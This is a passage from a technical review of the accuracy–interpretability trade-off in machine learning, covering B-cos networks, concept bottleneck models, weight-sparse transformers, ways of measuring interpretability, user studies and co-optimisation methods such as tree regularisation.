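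Raising the power B from 1.25 to 2.5 lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images, from 93.8% to 92.4%, but it made the explanations better at picking out the right part of an image.

#### Results on ImageNet

Böhle and colleagues first compared four B-cos networks with ordinary ones on the full ImageNet dataset. The B-cos networks ranged from 0.6 points more accurate to 1.9 points less accurate. One B-cos network, a DenseNet-121, caught up with its ordinary version after longer training, which the ordinary version didn't get.

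*B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023) tested many more networks. These results show how much the gap depends on the network and on the training recipe, meaning the schedule and the methods used to vary the training images:

| Network | Training recipe | Ordinary version | B-cos version |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Standard | 76.1% | 75.9% |
| ResNet-50 | Long | 80.9% | 79.5% |
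| ConvNeXt-Tiny | Long | 82.5% | 77.5% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | Long | 84.1% | 79.7% |
| Vision transformer, tiny | Shared by both versions | 70.3% | 60.0% |
| Vision transformer with convolutional layers, base | Shared by both versions | 76.8% | 77.1% |

With the long recipe, the best B-cos network was a ResNet-152, at 80.2%. The best ordinary network in that comparison reached 84.1%, so the cost of interpretability was 3.9 points. According to the paper, other researchers had carefully optimised the recipe for ordinary ConvNeXt models, and B-cos networks should improve with similar effort. This is a fair point, so the 3.9-point gap may overstate how much interpretability reduces accuracy.

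The paper also removed the biases from the ordinary networks, as in the B-cos versions. With the standard recipe, most of the gaps then disappeared or reversed, and the B-cos ResNet-101 was 6.2 points ahead. This comparison helps locate the source of the accuracy loss, but it isn't a fair measure of its size, because a developer who doesn't need the explanation has no reason to remove the biases.

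Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *B-cosification*, converted trained ordinary networks into B-cos networks by removing the biases, raising B from 1 to 2 and training them further. On average, this was 5.2 times as fast as training B-cos networks from scratch to the same accuracy. Five of the 12 converted networks were more accurate than the ordinary networks they started from.

That last result doesn't show that the B-cos design improves accuracy, because the comparison used the ordinary networks as downloaded, without further training. The choice of downloaded weights can also reverse the result. Torchvision, the software library that supplied the ordinary networks, offers two sets of trained weights for ResNet-50, the second from longer training with more varied images. Conversion raised accuracy from 76.1% to 76.5% with the first set but lowered it from 80.9% to 77.3% with the second.

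#### Results on text

*B-cos LM* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2025) applies the same conversion to BERT, a language model that developers often adapt for classification. With the same training settings, the B-cos version was about one point less accurate than ordinary BERT on news topics and hate speech, and 4.21 points less accurate on film reviews.

They compared the explanations with six post-hoc methods, using three measures of faithfulness on each of the three datasets. The B-cos explanations did best in eight of the nine tests. The exception was one measure on film reviews, where a method based on Shapley values, like SHAP, scored slightly higher when applied to ordinary BERT. Film reviews also had the largest loss of accuracy, so they combined the largest loss with the least consistent gain in faithfulness.

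### Concept layers for text

B-cos explanations for text show how much each word contributed. A concept layer is meant to describe the reasons in more general terms, such as "overpriced food" in a restaurant review. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, build such a classifier in five steps:

1. ChatGPT lists concepts for each class.
2. A separate model that measures similarity of meaning scores every concept against every training text.
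3. A correction step sets the score to zero if it is negative or if the concept came from the list for a different class.
4. The language model learns to predict the corrected scores.
5. A linear layer, with a penalty that keeps most weights at zero, learns to predict the class from the concept scores.

The baseline is RoBERTa, a relatively small language model, fine-tuned normally on the same task. Sun and colleagues also tested an approach, based on earlier work, in which another language model judges the concepts for each text. This approach was so slow that they limited it to 1,000 texts per dataset.

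| Classifier | Film reviews | Yelp reviews | News topics | Encyclopedia topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RoBERTa | 94.6% | 97.8% | 95.1% | 99.2% |
| Concept layer, uncorrected scores | 90.1% | 93.1% | 90.1% | 98.3% |
| Concept layer, corrected scores | 94.1% | 98.1% | 94.5% | 99.3% |
| Concepts judged by a language model | 92.7% | 95.3% | 89.7% | 98.4% |

Sun and colleagues conclude that the corrected version matches the black box. It does match in accuracy, but the correction uses the class label. Suppose a negative film review praises the acting, and "strong performances" is listed as a concept for positive reviews. The correction sets that concept to zero, although the review clearly expresses it. The network therefore learns to give the concept a high score only when it predicts that the whole review is positive.

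The classifier never receives the labels of the test texts, so its accuracy on them is genuine. But after the correction, each concept score partly measures the class instead of the concept, which is a form of concept leakage. VLG-CBM, the image model that looks only for concepts listed for the correct class, has a similar weakness.

The correction may also remove real mistakes, as Sun and colleagues intend, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. As a rough check, the bottom row of the table shows a version in which a language model judged the concepts from each text. That version was 0.7 to 5.4 points less accurate than ordinary RoBERTa. Some of this loss must come from training on only 1,000 texts, while two of the full datasets have 560,000. That version was still more accurate than the uncorrected concept layer on three of the four datasets, although Sun and colleagues describe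 the uncorrected layer as clearly better.

*Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) places concept stages at different layers of a transformer, whereas many earlier models have only one, near the output. This gives an auditor more stages to inspect, but the scores at each stage must still measure the concepts they are named after.

### Removing most of the connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code without naming any concepts in advance. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained. Each neuron then has few connections, so a person has a better chance of tracing what it does.

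Gao and colleagues studied language models, which predict the next piece of a text, and didn't measure their accuracy on ordinary classification benchmarks. The results are still relevant to classifiers. The researchers tested interpretability on 20 tasks in which the model acts as a two-class classifier, choosing between two continuations, such as a single or a double quotation mark at the end of a string. Text classifiers such as BERT and RoBERTa are also transformers, so developers could try the same restriction on them.

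For each task, an algorithm removed as many parts of the network as possible while keeping the loss at a chosen level. It removed a part by fixing that part's activity at its average value. Gao and colleagues call what remains a circuit and measure interpretability by counting its connections. At the same loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary, dense model that predicted code about equally well.

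The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. A later part of the network finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the whole text. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that the model would leave out a bracket in a long list, because the average would become too weak. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, so studying the sparse model also revealed a fault in less interpretable ones.

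With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse, which is the within-family trade-off again. Larger models with the same number of non-zero weights had both smaller circuits and better predictions, so increasing the size improved the whole Pareto frontier.

That gain requires far more computing. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much as dense models of similar ability, for both training and use. Gao and colleagues see room for improvement, but they consider it infeasible to build the most capable models this way. They also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

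Small circuits aren't always easy to understand. The researchers chose three that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, spending about a day on each. The bracket circuit's main parts have 283 connections to the rest of the network, so it would have been hard to find without knowing the task. But *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial share of the remaining weights could be explained one at a time, a far larger share than in dense models.

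### Computing, labels and fair baselines

A comparison of accuracy alone would miss most of the cost of the sparse transformers. The other designs also differ in the computing and labels they need:

| Design | Extra computing | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | Separate stages to attach prototypes to image patches and refit the last layer | None |
| GraphNNK | A search through the training set for each prediction | None |
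| AsymMirai | None for predictions, which take fewer steps than Mirai's | None |
| B-cos networks | Up to 60% more time for training and use in the 2022 version | None |
| Concept layer for text | About 1.6 hours to score the largest datasets; training takes about as long as ordinary fine-tuning | Automatic concept scores for every training text |
| Weight-sparse transformers | 100 to 1,000 times as much | None |

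A team with a fixed budget can't train a sparse transformer a hundred times longer, so it would have to accept a weaker model. Crook and colleagues make the same point about developers' time.

Using a language model to judge every concept would have taken more than 266 million queries for the encyclopedia dataset alone. Automatic scores avoid those queries, but they were accurate enough to match the black box only after a correction that made their meaning less clear.

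In most of these experiments, the interpretable model and its baseline have the same pretraining. GraphNNK and its baseline use the same trained graph network, AsymMirai reuses Mirai's image network, and both text designs start from the same language model as their baselines. This is a good way to measure the effect of one restriction, but it doesn't measure the accuracy gap to the best available black box, which in 2026 is far stronger than BERT or RoBERTa.

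The accuracy gap can also change as the ordinary network improves. Better weights for ResNet-50 raised the ordinary network's accuracy by 4.8 points but the converted B-cos network's by only 0.8. A B-cos ResNet-50 trained from scratch with a long recipe reached 79.5%, which reduces the gap from 3.6 points to 1.4. More than half of the gap therefore came from the converted network's shorter training.

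## Does the answer depend on how interpretability is measured?

Most of the comparisons so far measure accuracy to a tenth of a percentage point but assume that one model is more interpretable than the other. Plotting a trade-off curve requires measuring both. Metrics for predictive performance can disagree, but all of them compare predictions with known labels. Interpretability has no equivalent of these labels, and different measures can rank the same models in opposite orders. *Improving Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) links the dispute over the trade-off partly to this lack of an objective measure.

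### Three trees on two scales

Suppose a bank has three decision trees that predict whether an applicant will default. Predicting for one applicant takes two questions in tree A, three in B and four in C. The number of nodes (questions plus final answers) roughly doubles from each tree to the next. Tree A is small because its questions use technical ratios that the bank's analysts invented. The questions in tree C are about familiar things such as income and missed payments. The bank gives its loan officers each tree and some new applicants, and asks them to work out the tree's predictions.

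| Tree | Nodes | Accuracy | Officers' answers that match the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 80% | 76% |
| B | 15 | 84% | 81% |
| C | 31 | 88% | 87% |

If interpretability means having few nodes, all three trees are on the Pareto frontier, so each gain in accuracy makes the model less interpretable. If it is measured by the officers' test score, C is both the most accurate and the most interpretable, so there is no trade-off.

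Both measures are valid, but they suit different readers. An officer handling one applicant follows a single path through the tree, so she answers only two more questions with C than with A. An auditor has to check every path, 16 in C and 4 in A, so the node count better reflects his work.

The unit also affects the shape of the curve. Going from A to B adds four points of accuracy for 8 extra nodes, and going from B to C adds another four for 16, so each further point seems to require giving up more interpretability. But each step adds exactly one question per applicant. A bend in a trade-off curve may therefore come only from the choice of unit.

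### Counting parts

Size is the easiest measure of interpretability to use. Researchers count leaves, rules, non-zero coefficients or connections, and anyone who repeats the count gets the same number. The limit of seven parts in the study of 90 tabular datasets is based on size. Size works best for comparing models within one family, because a leaf, a coefficient and a network weight aren't equally hard to understand.

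A count also doesn't measure whether people understand what the parts mean. Rossberg and colleagues give the example of a bank that tells an applicant their loan was refused because their "character" score was too low. The explanation is short, but useless to someone who doesn't know what the score measures. Their Feature Understandability Scale has users rate each feature on eight or nine five-point items, covering how well they understand the feature and its relation to the outcome, and averages the ratings. In the example above, tree C's features would probably score higher than tree A's. But the scale measures how well people think they understand a feature, and it doesn't cover how the model combines the features.

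### Ranking models by type

To compare models of different types, researchers often rank the types by interpretability first. Obster, Ciolacu and Humpe (2024), in *Balancing Predictive Performance and Interpretability in Machine Learning*, took an existing ranking of types and used the number of parameters only to order models within each type. They applied the resulting ranking to models that predict daily bicycle traffic in four cities. Among the interpretable models, those ranked as more interpretable predicted less well, but they found no such relationship among the black boxes.

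On this scale, every model of a higher-ranked type counts as more interpretable than every model of a lower-ranked type, whatever their sizes. If linear models rank above trees, a linear model with a thousand features scores higher than a tree with three leaves. The result therefore depends on whether the types are ranked correctly.

*Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!* (Herm, Heinrich and colleagues, 2022) tested common rankings of models by explainability on medical students. Published charts usually rank linear regression as the most explainable, followed by decision trees, support vector machines, ensembles such as random forests, and deep networks. The researchers trained one model of each type to detect heart disease from a table of 303 patients, and another set to detect tumours in 3,762 brain scans. About 100 students per task saw how each model presented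 its predictions and rated the explanation from 1 to 7.

The students' ranking didn't match the charts. They rated the random forest about as highly as the single tree, and linear regression about the same as the support vector machine. On the brain scans, they rated the deep network far below the rest because it provided no explanation of its own. Herm and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is much less gradual than the charts show. Wanner, Herm and colleagues (2021) reached the same conclusion in an earlier study using four datasets.

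A good rating doesn't prove that anyone understood the model. Herm and colleagues suspect that students liked the forest, which had 100 trees, because its explanation looked like a tree. In a second experiment, they added five types of explanation to the brain-scan network, and 98 people rated every type as better than no explanation. The network was the same each time, so the ratings depended on what people saw as well as on the model.

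Linear regression's accuracy is also weak evidence about what readable models can achieve. It classified only 44.5% of the brain scans correctly, whereas labelling every scan "no tumour" would have been correct for 55%.

### Testing what people can do

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, gave people tasks as well as asking for ratings, in two public policy settings. In one, a model predicts which Portuguese students will fail, so that schools can offer them tutoring. In the other, it predicts which houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors know where to send inspectors. For the first setting they recruited 168 people who worked in schools, and for the second, 168 who worked in property.

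Each participant used one black box and one interpretable model, in random order. The black box was a random forest, either with or without a SHAP chart for the case at hand. The interpretable model was a decision tree with its diagram or a linear regression with its formula. All participants also saw how important each feature was to the model overall. They then had to:

1. predict how the model would classify a particular student or house
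2. name the feature that mattered most to the model overall
3. rate how well they understood the model and how confusing it was

On average, people did not do significantly better with the interpretable models on either task, and in both settings they found those models more confusing. Participants reported confusion in about a third of all responses. In the school survey, confused participants did much worse at predicting the output, except with the random forest that had no SHAP chart.

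These averages hide large differences between models. In the housing survey, people predicted the decision tree's output significantly better than that of linear regression or the random forest without SHAP. They did best with the random forest with SHAP. But they did worst with the tree when asked to name the most important feature. With linear regression, 71 of 84 people chose the right feature. With the tree, at most 30 of 76 could have, since no answer got more than 30 votes. Many picked the feature at the top of the tree diagram, which isn't necessarily the most important one overall.

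These results are a serious problem for ranking interpretability by model type. The decision tree was easier than linear regression on one task and harder on the other, so no single ranking of the two fits both tasks. Adding a SHAP chart also changed how well people did with the same random forest.

The study is much weaker evidence that black boxes are as interpretable as readable models. A difference that isn't statistically significant may still exist, and the study didn't include a neural network. Everyone, including participants with a black box, could find the answer to the second task in the list of feature importances. Above all, neither task asked participants to find a mistake in the model. Someone can predict a model's output well without noticing a misleading pattern, such as the link between asthma and low risk.

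Bell and colleagues also suggest that a black box can be both the most accurate and the most explainable model. They measured accuracy partly by precision among the highest-scoring quarter of cases, since schools and assessors can act on only that many. On the housing data, the best black box scored 0.85 and the best interpretable model scored 0.78. But that black box was XGBoost, a boosted-tree model that no survey participant saw. The random forest in the survey tied with the decision tree at 0.78 on the housing data and with linear regression at 0.70 in the school setting.

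Complete information about a model doesn't necessarily help people. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), participants who saw the full structure of a model first didn't consistently do better on later questions. Charts of feature importance helped people understand the information in the charts more than the full structure did.

### Can people use visual explanations?

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 studies of image models, with 50 people each. It compares four methods on photographs of birds. GradCAM is a post-hoc method that highlights the regions behind an ordinary network's prediction. BagNet, the network that looks at small patches, produces a heat map as part of its calculation. ProtoPNet matches parts of the photograph to stored examples, and ProtoTree arranges such matches in a decision tree.

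In the first task, people saw one prediction with its explanation and said whether they thought the prediction was correct. In the second, they saw explanations for four possible species, without the names, and had to choose the correct species. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

| Method | Wrong predictions that people believed | Right choice among four, when the model was right | Right choice among four, when the model was wrong |
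|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 67.2% | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet | 57.6% | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 53.6% | 54.5% | Not tested |
| ProtoTree | 62.8% | 33.8% | Not tested |

With all four methods, people believed more than half of the wrong predictions. When the model was right, GradCAM helped people more than the other methods did, even though it is the only one that explains a black-box model after the fact. But people using GradCAM did little better than guessing when the model was wrong.

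People also found the interpretable designs harder to follow than their structure suggests. BagNet predicts the species with the strongest heat map, so anyone who can pick out the reddest of four maps knows its prediction. People identified the prediction only about half the time, even when it was correct. ProtoTree's similarity scores barely correlated (0.06) with people's judgements of how similar two bird parts looked. People answered 86.5% of the questions about a simple decision tree correctly, so an inability to follow trees doesn't explain this mismatch.

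The participants were online workers, and bird experts might have spotted more errors. Kim and colleagues also simplified the explanations. ProtoTree's 511 decision nodes overwhelmed people in pilot studies, so participants in the second task made only the last two decisions themselves. Tests like these also measure whether an explanation is useful, not whether it is faithful to the model.

Automatic scores can't replace such tests. For GradCAM, Kim and colleagues calculated three common measures of how well a heat map covers the object in the picture. None was meaningfully related to people's confidence or choices.

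### Automatic scores for concepts

Concept models allow a more direct check, because researchers can compare the predicted concepts with labels made by people. *Clarity*, published in January 2026, combines three quantities that each run from 0 to 1:

- **Sparsity (S)** is the share of concepts that the model leaves inactive for an image.
- **Precision (P)** is the share of active concepts that really are present.
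- **Accuracy (A)** is the share of images that the model classifies correctly.

The score is their harmonic mean, which is low if any one of them is low:

Clarity = 3 / (1/S + 1/P + 1/A)

The following three models were tested on the CUB bird photographs, which have 312 concepts. One learned its concepts from human labels. The other two used the vision-language model CLIP to score the concepts, and each limited the number of active concepts in a different way.

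| Model | Active concepts per photo | Precision | Yes/no concept accuracy | Species accuracy | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from labels | About 11 | 0.538 | 90.2% | 77.5% | 0.72 |
| CLIP, fewer concepts | About 8 | 0.175 | 88.2% | 68.8% | 0.37 |
| CLIP, more concepts | About 51 | 0.153 | 78.5% | 83.2% | 0.33 |

Among the bird models, the one with the highest Clarity was 5.7 points less accurate than the most accurate one. On a dataset of scenes, the difference was 8.7 points. The most accurate bird model used about 51 concepts per photograph, and on average roughly 85% of them were wrong. *Clarity* treats such low precision as a sign of concept leakage. The differences in accuracy may not equal the full loss due to interpretability, because the researchers set each model's threshold to maximise its Clarity instead of its accuracy.

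The table also shows why yes/no concept accuracy, a common measure for concept models, is misleading. The first two models differ by only two points on it, although one is three times as precise as the other. Most concepts are absent from any given photograph, so a model can score well by marking nearly everything absent. One blackbird in the dataset has 28 of the 312 concepts, and a model that marked every concept absent would be 91% accurate on that bird, which is higher than any model's average in the table.

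Clarity improves on that measure, but it can't serve as the interpretability axis of a trade-off curve. It includes accuracy, so a model can gain Clarity by classifying more birds correctly while its explanations stay the same. The sparsity term also depends on the length of the concept list. Adding 312 unused concepts to the first model's list would raise its sparsity from 0.966 to 0.983, although readers would still see the same 11 concepts. Clarity also doesn't measure information that bypasses the concepts, so that information needs a separate score.

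*Clarity* checked its score against human judgement by showing 50 people the active concepts for 30 images each and asking whether the model had classified each image correctly. People's average confidence in a model correlated almost perfectly with its Clarity score (0.97) and nearly as well with its precision alone (0.94). The reported p-values imply that these correlations were calculated from only eight models. More importantly, the study measured trust without checking whether it was justified. Kim and colleagues had already found that people believe many explanations of wrong predictions, so people may not be able to detect the errors of a model they trust.

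### How much accuracy would people give up?

Kim and colleagues also asked their participants how accurate a model without explanations would have to be before they preferred it to one with explanations. On average, it had to be more accurate by:

- 6.2 percentage points for a low-risk use, such as identifying birds
- 8.2 points for a medium-risk use, such as automatic grocery checkout
- 10.9 points for a high-risk use, such as self-driving cars

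These margins are larger than many of the measured gaps in accuracy. The original concept bottleneck model, for example, was 3.7 points less accurate than an ordinary network at classifying birds, so the average participant would have preferred it if its explanations were as appealing as those in the study. But participants wanted these margins before giving up explanations that had often failed to help them tell right predictions from wrong ones. They may value having access to a model's reasons, or they may overestimate how much the reasons help.

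In *Explainability Versus Accuracy of Machine Learning Models*, Hammann and Wouters (2025) gave 40 cost experts at a German carmaker a similar choice. The task was to estimate how a design change would affect the cost of a new car. This is a regression problem, but the experts faced the same choice between accuracy and explainability as a user of a classifier. They knew how accurate each of three models had been on the company's data, and each expert chose a model for 16 scenarios.

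| Model | Prediction error | Average explainability rating (out of 7) | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate from similar past products | 13.8 | 6.7 | 27% |
| Linear regression | 11.0 | 6.1 | 47% |
| Gradient-boosted model | 8.8 | 2.7 | 26% |

The experts chose the most accurate model only about a quarter of the time. They most often preferred linear regression, although its error was 25% larger. They rated linear regression only slightly less explainable than past products, but they rated the boosted model much less explainable than linear regression.

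Explainability mattered more to the experts early in a project and when the estimated cost was far above the target. Several said that a 20% overrun leads to meetings in which colleagues question every part, so the experts need to know what is driving the estimate. With a 5% overrun, they need to be sure that the gap is that small. Some also had a minimum standard for accuracy. One considered the estimates from past products far too inaccurate for individual assemblies, however easy they were to explain.

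The results also depended on how researchers measured what people value. Hammann and Wouters asked the experts directly how important explainability was in each scenario, and also inferred its importance from the model each expert chose. The experts' direct answers gave explainability significantly more weight in unpredictable projects, but their choices of model showed no significant effect. The margins of 6.2 to 10.9 points come only from direct questions about imagined models, so people choosing between real ones might accept a different margin.

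## Can a network be trained for accuracy and interpretability together?

Most of the methods described so far fix a readable form first and then train for accuracy alone. Co-optimisation makes interpretability a second goal of training or model selection. *Beyond Sparsity* (Wu, Hughes and colleagues, 2017) explains that training can lead a network to many solutions of similar accuracy, so some may be easier to interpret than others. An ordinary loss doesn't favour the more interpretable ones, but a developer can change it so that it does.

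### Penalties, limits and searches

The most common recipe adds a penalty to the loss:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × interpretability penalty

The penalty grows as the model gets harder to interpret, and λ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up to reduce the penalty. The joint CBM is trained this way, with the concept loss as its penalty. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) applies the same method to language models, adding several weighted interpretability losses and evaluating the resulting model on both goals. It argues that such constraints work best when applied while the network is still forming its internal representations.

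A developer can also set a hard limit, such as seven leaves, and look for the most accurate model within it, or search for the whole Pareto frontier and let the user choose a model afterwards.

A complexity penalty is convenient, but it can miss good compromises between accuracy and interpretability. Suppose there are three networks, and each one's complexity is the number of questions a reader must answer to reproduce a prediction. Each network's total is its error percentage plus λ times that number.

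| Network | Questions | Errors | Total, λ = 0.3 | Total, λ = 0.5 | Total, λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 16% | 19 | 21 | 23 |
| B | 20 | 12% | 18 | 22 | 26 |
| C | 30 | 6% | 15 | 21 | 27 |

All three networks are on the Pareto frontier, but B never has the lowest total, because it beats A only if λ is below 0.4 and beats C only if λ is above 0.6. A developer who tried every value of λ would therefore find only A and C, although B is the best network for a reader who can manage 20 questions but not 30. The developer could find B by setting a hard limit of 20 questions instead.

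B loses because it lies above the straight line from A to C, which passes through 11% errors at 20 questions. *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019), a paper on networks that learn several tasks at once, gives the general rule that a weighted sum can reach only the convex part of the frontier. If both losses are convex (bowl-shaped) functions of the model's weights, trying every value of λ should be enough to explore the whole frontier, according to *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022). But the losses of neural networks aren't convex, and *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) shows that a weighted sum can miss part of the frontier even for two-layer networks without non-linear functions. A trade-off curve drawn by varying λ may therefore leave out some of the best compromises.

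### What a gain on both goals can mean

Several papers report that co-optimisation improved accuracy and interpretability at once. Suppose a fourth network, D, needs 30 questions and has a 14% error rate. If a penalty turns D into B, both numbers improve, but only because D was poorly trained, and the penalty brought it up to the existing frontier without moving the frontier itself.

If training instead produced a network with 20 questions and 5% errors, it would beat both B and C. That would be a gain in both accuracy and interpretability, because no earlier model was that good.

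The number of questions can also fall without the network becoming easier to understand. For example, if the questions come from a decision tree that imitates the network, the tree may get shorter but imitate the network less well. Training has then improved only a proxy for interpretability.

Researchers need to compare the new model with the best-trained alternatives to check that it hasn't merely caught up with them. They also need to test interpretability with a measure that wasn't part of the training loss, since the model may have improved only on the proxy it was trained to optimize.

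### Networks that resemble small trees

Wu and colleagues penalise a network according to the size of the decision tree that would imitate it, a method they call tree regularisation. They calculate the penalty in three steps:

1. Record the network's yes/no predictions on the training cases.
2. Fit a decision tree to those predictions and prune it.
3. Count how many questions the tree asks about an average case. This average path length is the penalty.

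They chose path length over the total number of nodes because a good tree may need long branches for a few unusual cases while most cases take a short path.

Like F1, path length has no useful gradient, so the researchers train a second, small network to estimate path length from the first network's weights, and use the estimator's gradient instead. They refit the second network only once every 25 passes through the data. In their speech experiment, this added less than 4% to the training time.

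They tested the method on networks that read a series of measurements. One reads 35 vital signs and laboratory results, hour by hour, to predict death, the need for mechanical ventilation and three other outcomes for patients with sepsis. Others predict the results of HIV treatment or recognise speech sounds. For each task, the researchers varied λ and plotted AUC against path length. They did the same with the standard L1 and L2 penalties, which keep a network's weights small. At short path lengths, tree regularisation gave clearly higher AUCs:

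| Task | Average path length | Gain in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis outcomes | 2–10 | 0.05–0.10 |
| Speech sounds | 20–30 | 0.05–0.10 |
| HIV: low immune cell count | 10–15 | 0.03–0.15 |
| HIV: poor adherence to treatment | 19–25 | 0.03–0.05 |

The networks also usually beat decision trees trained directly on the real labels. However, the plot shows the network's AUC against the path length of the tree trained to mimic it, so the apparent gain at the simple end of the frontier combines measurements of two different models. That tree agreed with the network on 81% to 93% of test cases, depending on the outcome, with the lowest agreement for deaths in hospital.

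A hospital would have to choose between the network and the tree. If it uses the network, the tree is a post-hoc explanation that is sometimes wrong. If it uses the tree, it gets a simulatable model, but not the AUC in the plot. For example, if the network is right about 85% of patients and the tree agrees with it on 81%, the tree could be right about only 66%, which happens when the network is right in every disagreement. High agreement can also be misleading when an outcome is rare, because both models may answer "no" for almost everyone.

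The trees were still useful to a specialist in sepsis, who could check them in a way that measuring path length doesn't allow. He found it sensible that the ventilation tree relied on measures of breathing. The tree for deaths in hospital predicted a high risk for some young patients with no organ failure and a low risk for others with organ failure, which led to hypotheses about variables missing from the data.

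A single small decision tree can't imitate every accurate network. In *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019) therefore divide patients into groups that doctors already use, such as surgical and non-surgical patients in intensive care. They then penalise the network for the size of a separate tree in each group. Each tree can stay small, but someone who wants to check the whole network has to read all of them.

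A network can also correct a simpler model. *Beyond Sparsity* combines a network with a hidden Markov model, which sorts each hour of a patient's stay into one of a few states. On the ventilation task, the combination reached an AUC of 0.88 with an average path length of 28, whereas the network alone needed 60. The path length counts only the questions about the network's part, so it leaves out the effort of understanding the states.

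### Searching for the whole frontier

Schneider, Bischl and Thomas (2023), in *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models*, avoid choosing a λ at all. They search for models that do well on AUC and on three measures of simplicity:

- the share of features that the model uses
- the share of feature pairs that interact
- the share of features whose effect isn't monotone, meaning that raising the feature can push the prediction either up or down

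Suppose a table about borrowers has 10 features, and a model uses four of them: income, debt, age and missed payments. The share of features used is 4/10 = 0.4. Income, debt and age all interact with each other, but missed payments don't interact with any of them, so three of the 45 possible pairs interact, or about 0.07. If only missed payments must have a monotone effect, the share of features used without that requirement is 3/10 = 0.3. Lower values are better on all three measures.

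The search starts with 100 configurations, each specifying which features to use, which groups may interact and which groups must have monotone effects. It then repeatedly combines and alters the better ones, and keeps the configurations closest to the frontier.

The researchers used this search to configure XGBoost, a boosted-tree method, on 20 two-class datasets and compared the results with those of four methods that don't directly optimise for simplicity. The table gives the share of runs in which the search found a model at least as good as the other method's on all four goals and better on at least one.

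| Rival | Share of runs in which the search beat it |
|---|---|
| Random forest, untuned | 81% |
| EBM | 46% |
| XGBoost tuned for AUC alone | 40% |
| Elastic net (a linear model) | 30% |

The comparison with EBMs is less impressive than it looks. An EBM uses every feature and can't guarantee monotone effects, so it automatically gets the worst possible score on two of the three simplicity measures. A competitor only has to match it on AUC and interactions. Some EBMs also ran out of time before the researchers could tune them.

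The search also has more chances to win by luck, because it produces a set of models while each rival method had only one. It counts as beating a rival if any model in the set does better on the test data.

The comparison with XGBoost is the most informative, because the search also uses XGBoost. Schneider and colleagues report that the search's most accurate models performed about as well as XGBoost tuned for AUC, but used fewer features and interactions. The ordinary XGBoost models were therefore more complex than necessary, which supports Rudin's view that developers often accept complexity that gains them nothing.

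But these simpler models may still be black boxes. XGBoost can combine four features in hundreds of trees, and the researchers acknowledge that low scores on their measures don't guarantee interpretability. They didn't test neural networks. They suggest the search might work for networks, but someone would first have to design a network that satisfies the limits on interactions and monotone effects.

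### Penalising the side channel

A side channel makes a concept model more accurate but harder to interpret. In *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025) measure how much such a model relies on its side channel and then train the model to rely on it less.

They run each model in two modes. The default mode works normally. In bottleneck mode, they replace the side channel's output with a value that is the same for every image, so the prediction can depend only on the concepts. The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of cases in which both modes predict the same label:

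SIS = (cases with the same prediction in both modes) / (all cases)

If 600 of 1,000 test predictions stay the same, the score is 60%. The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 62% for this example, but its own formula gives a wider one. The formula states that the chance of an error of at least ε is no more than 2e^(−2nε²), where n is the number of cases. Setting this to 0.05 with n = 1,000 gives

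ε = √(ln 40 / 2,000) = 0.043

The interval should therefore be 55.7% to 64.3%. An interval of two points either way would take about 4,600 cases.

The score has no useful gradient either, so Debot and Marra penalise the difference between the probabilities that the two modes produce:

loss = label loss + α × concept loss + β × difference between the two modes

For example, if a model gives a face a 0.9 probability of being young in default mode and 0.6 in bottleneck mode, one simple measure of the difference is 0.3. With β = 0.5, this adds 0.15 to the loss.

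#### Celebrity faces

On CelebA, a set of 200,000 photographs of celebrities, the models used concepts such as grey hair to predict whether a face was male, young or attractive. The most accurate linear model scored 84.94% without the penalty and 84.75% with it. Many of the largest weights for "young" belonged to unnamed units in the side channel when the model was trained without the penalty, but to named concepts when it was trained with it.

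The loss of 0.19 points is tiny, but it comes from the most accurate penalised model. The researchers tried many values of β, some as low as 0.0001, so the figure doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by closing the side channel. The concepts on CelebA are incomplete, so a model that doesn't use its side channel at all has less information. Users can use the paper's trade-off curves to decide how much accuracy to give up for a higher score.

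#### Adding handwritten digits

In the other experiment, the models predicted the sum of two handwritten digits. The concepts are the digits themselves, which are enough to determine the sum. Even so, models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on their side channels. Models that used a neural network to get from the concepts to the label were below the frontier without the penalty. With it, they reached the frontier because they stopped relying on the side channel and stayed highly accurate.

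Models with a linear label layer were either accurate but dependent on the side channel, or independent of it but very inaccurate. To see why in a simpler case, suppose a label is positive when exactly one of two concepts is present. No weighted sum of the two concepts can separate the positive cases from the negative ones. A side channel can help by supplying one unit for "the first but not the second" and another for "the second but not the first", which the label layer can add together.

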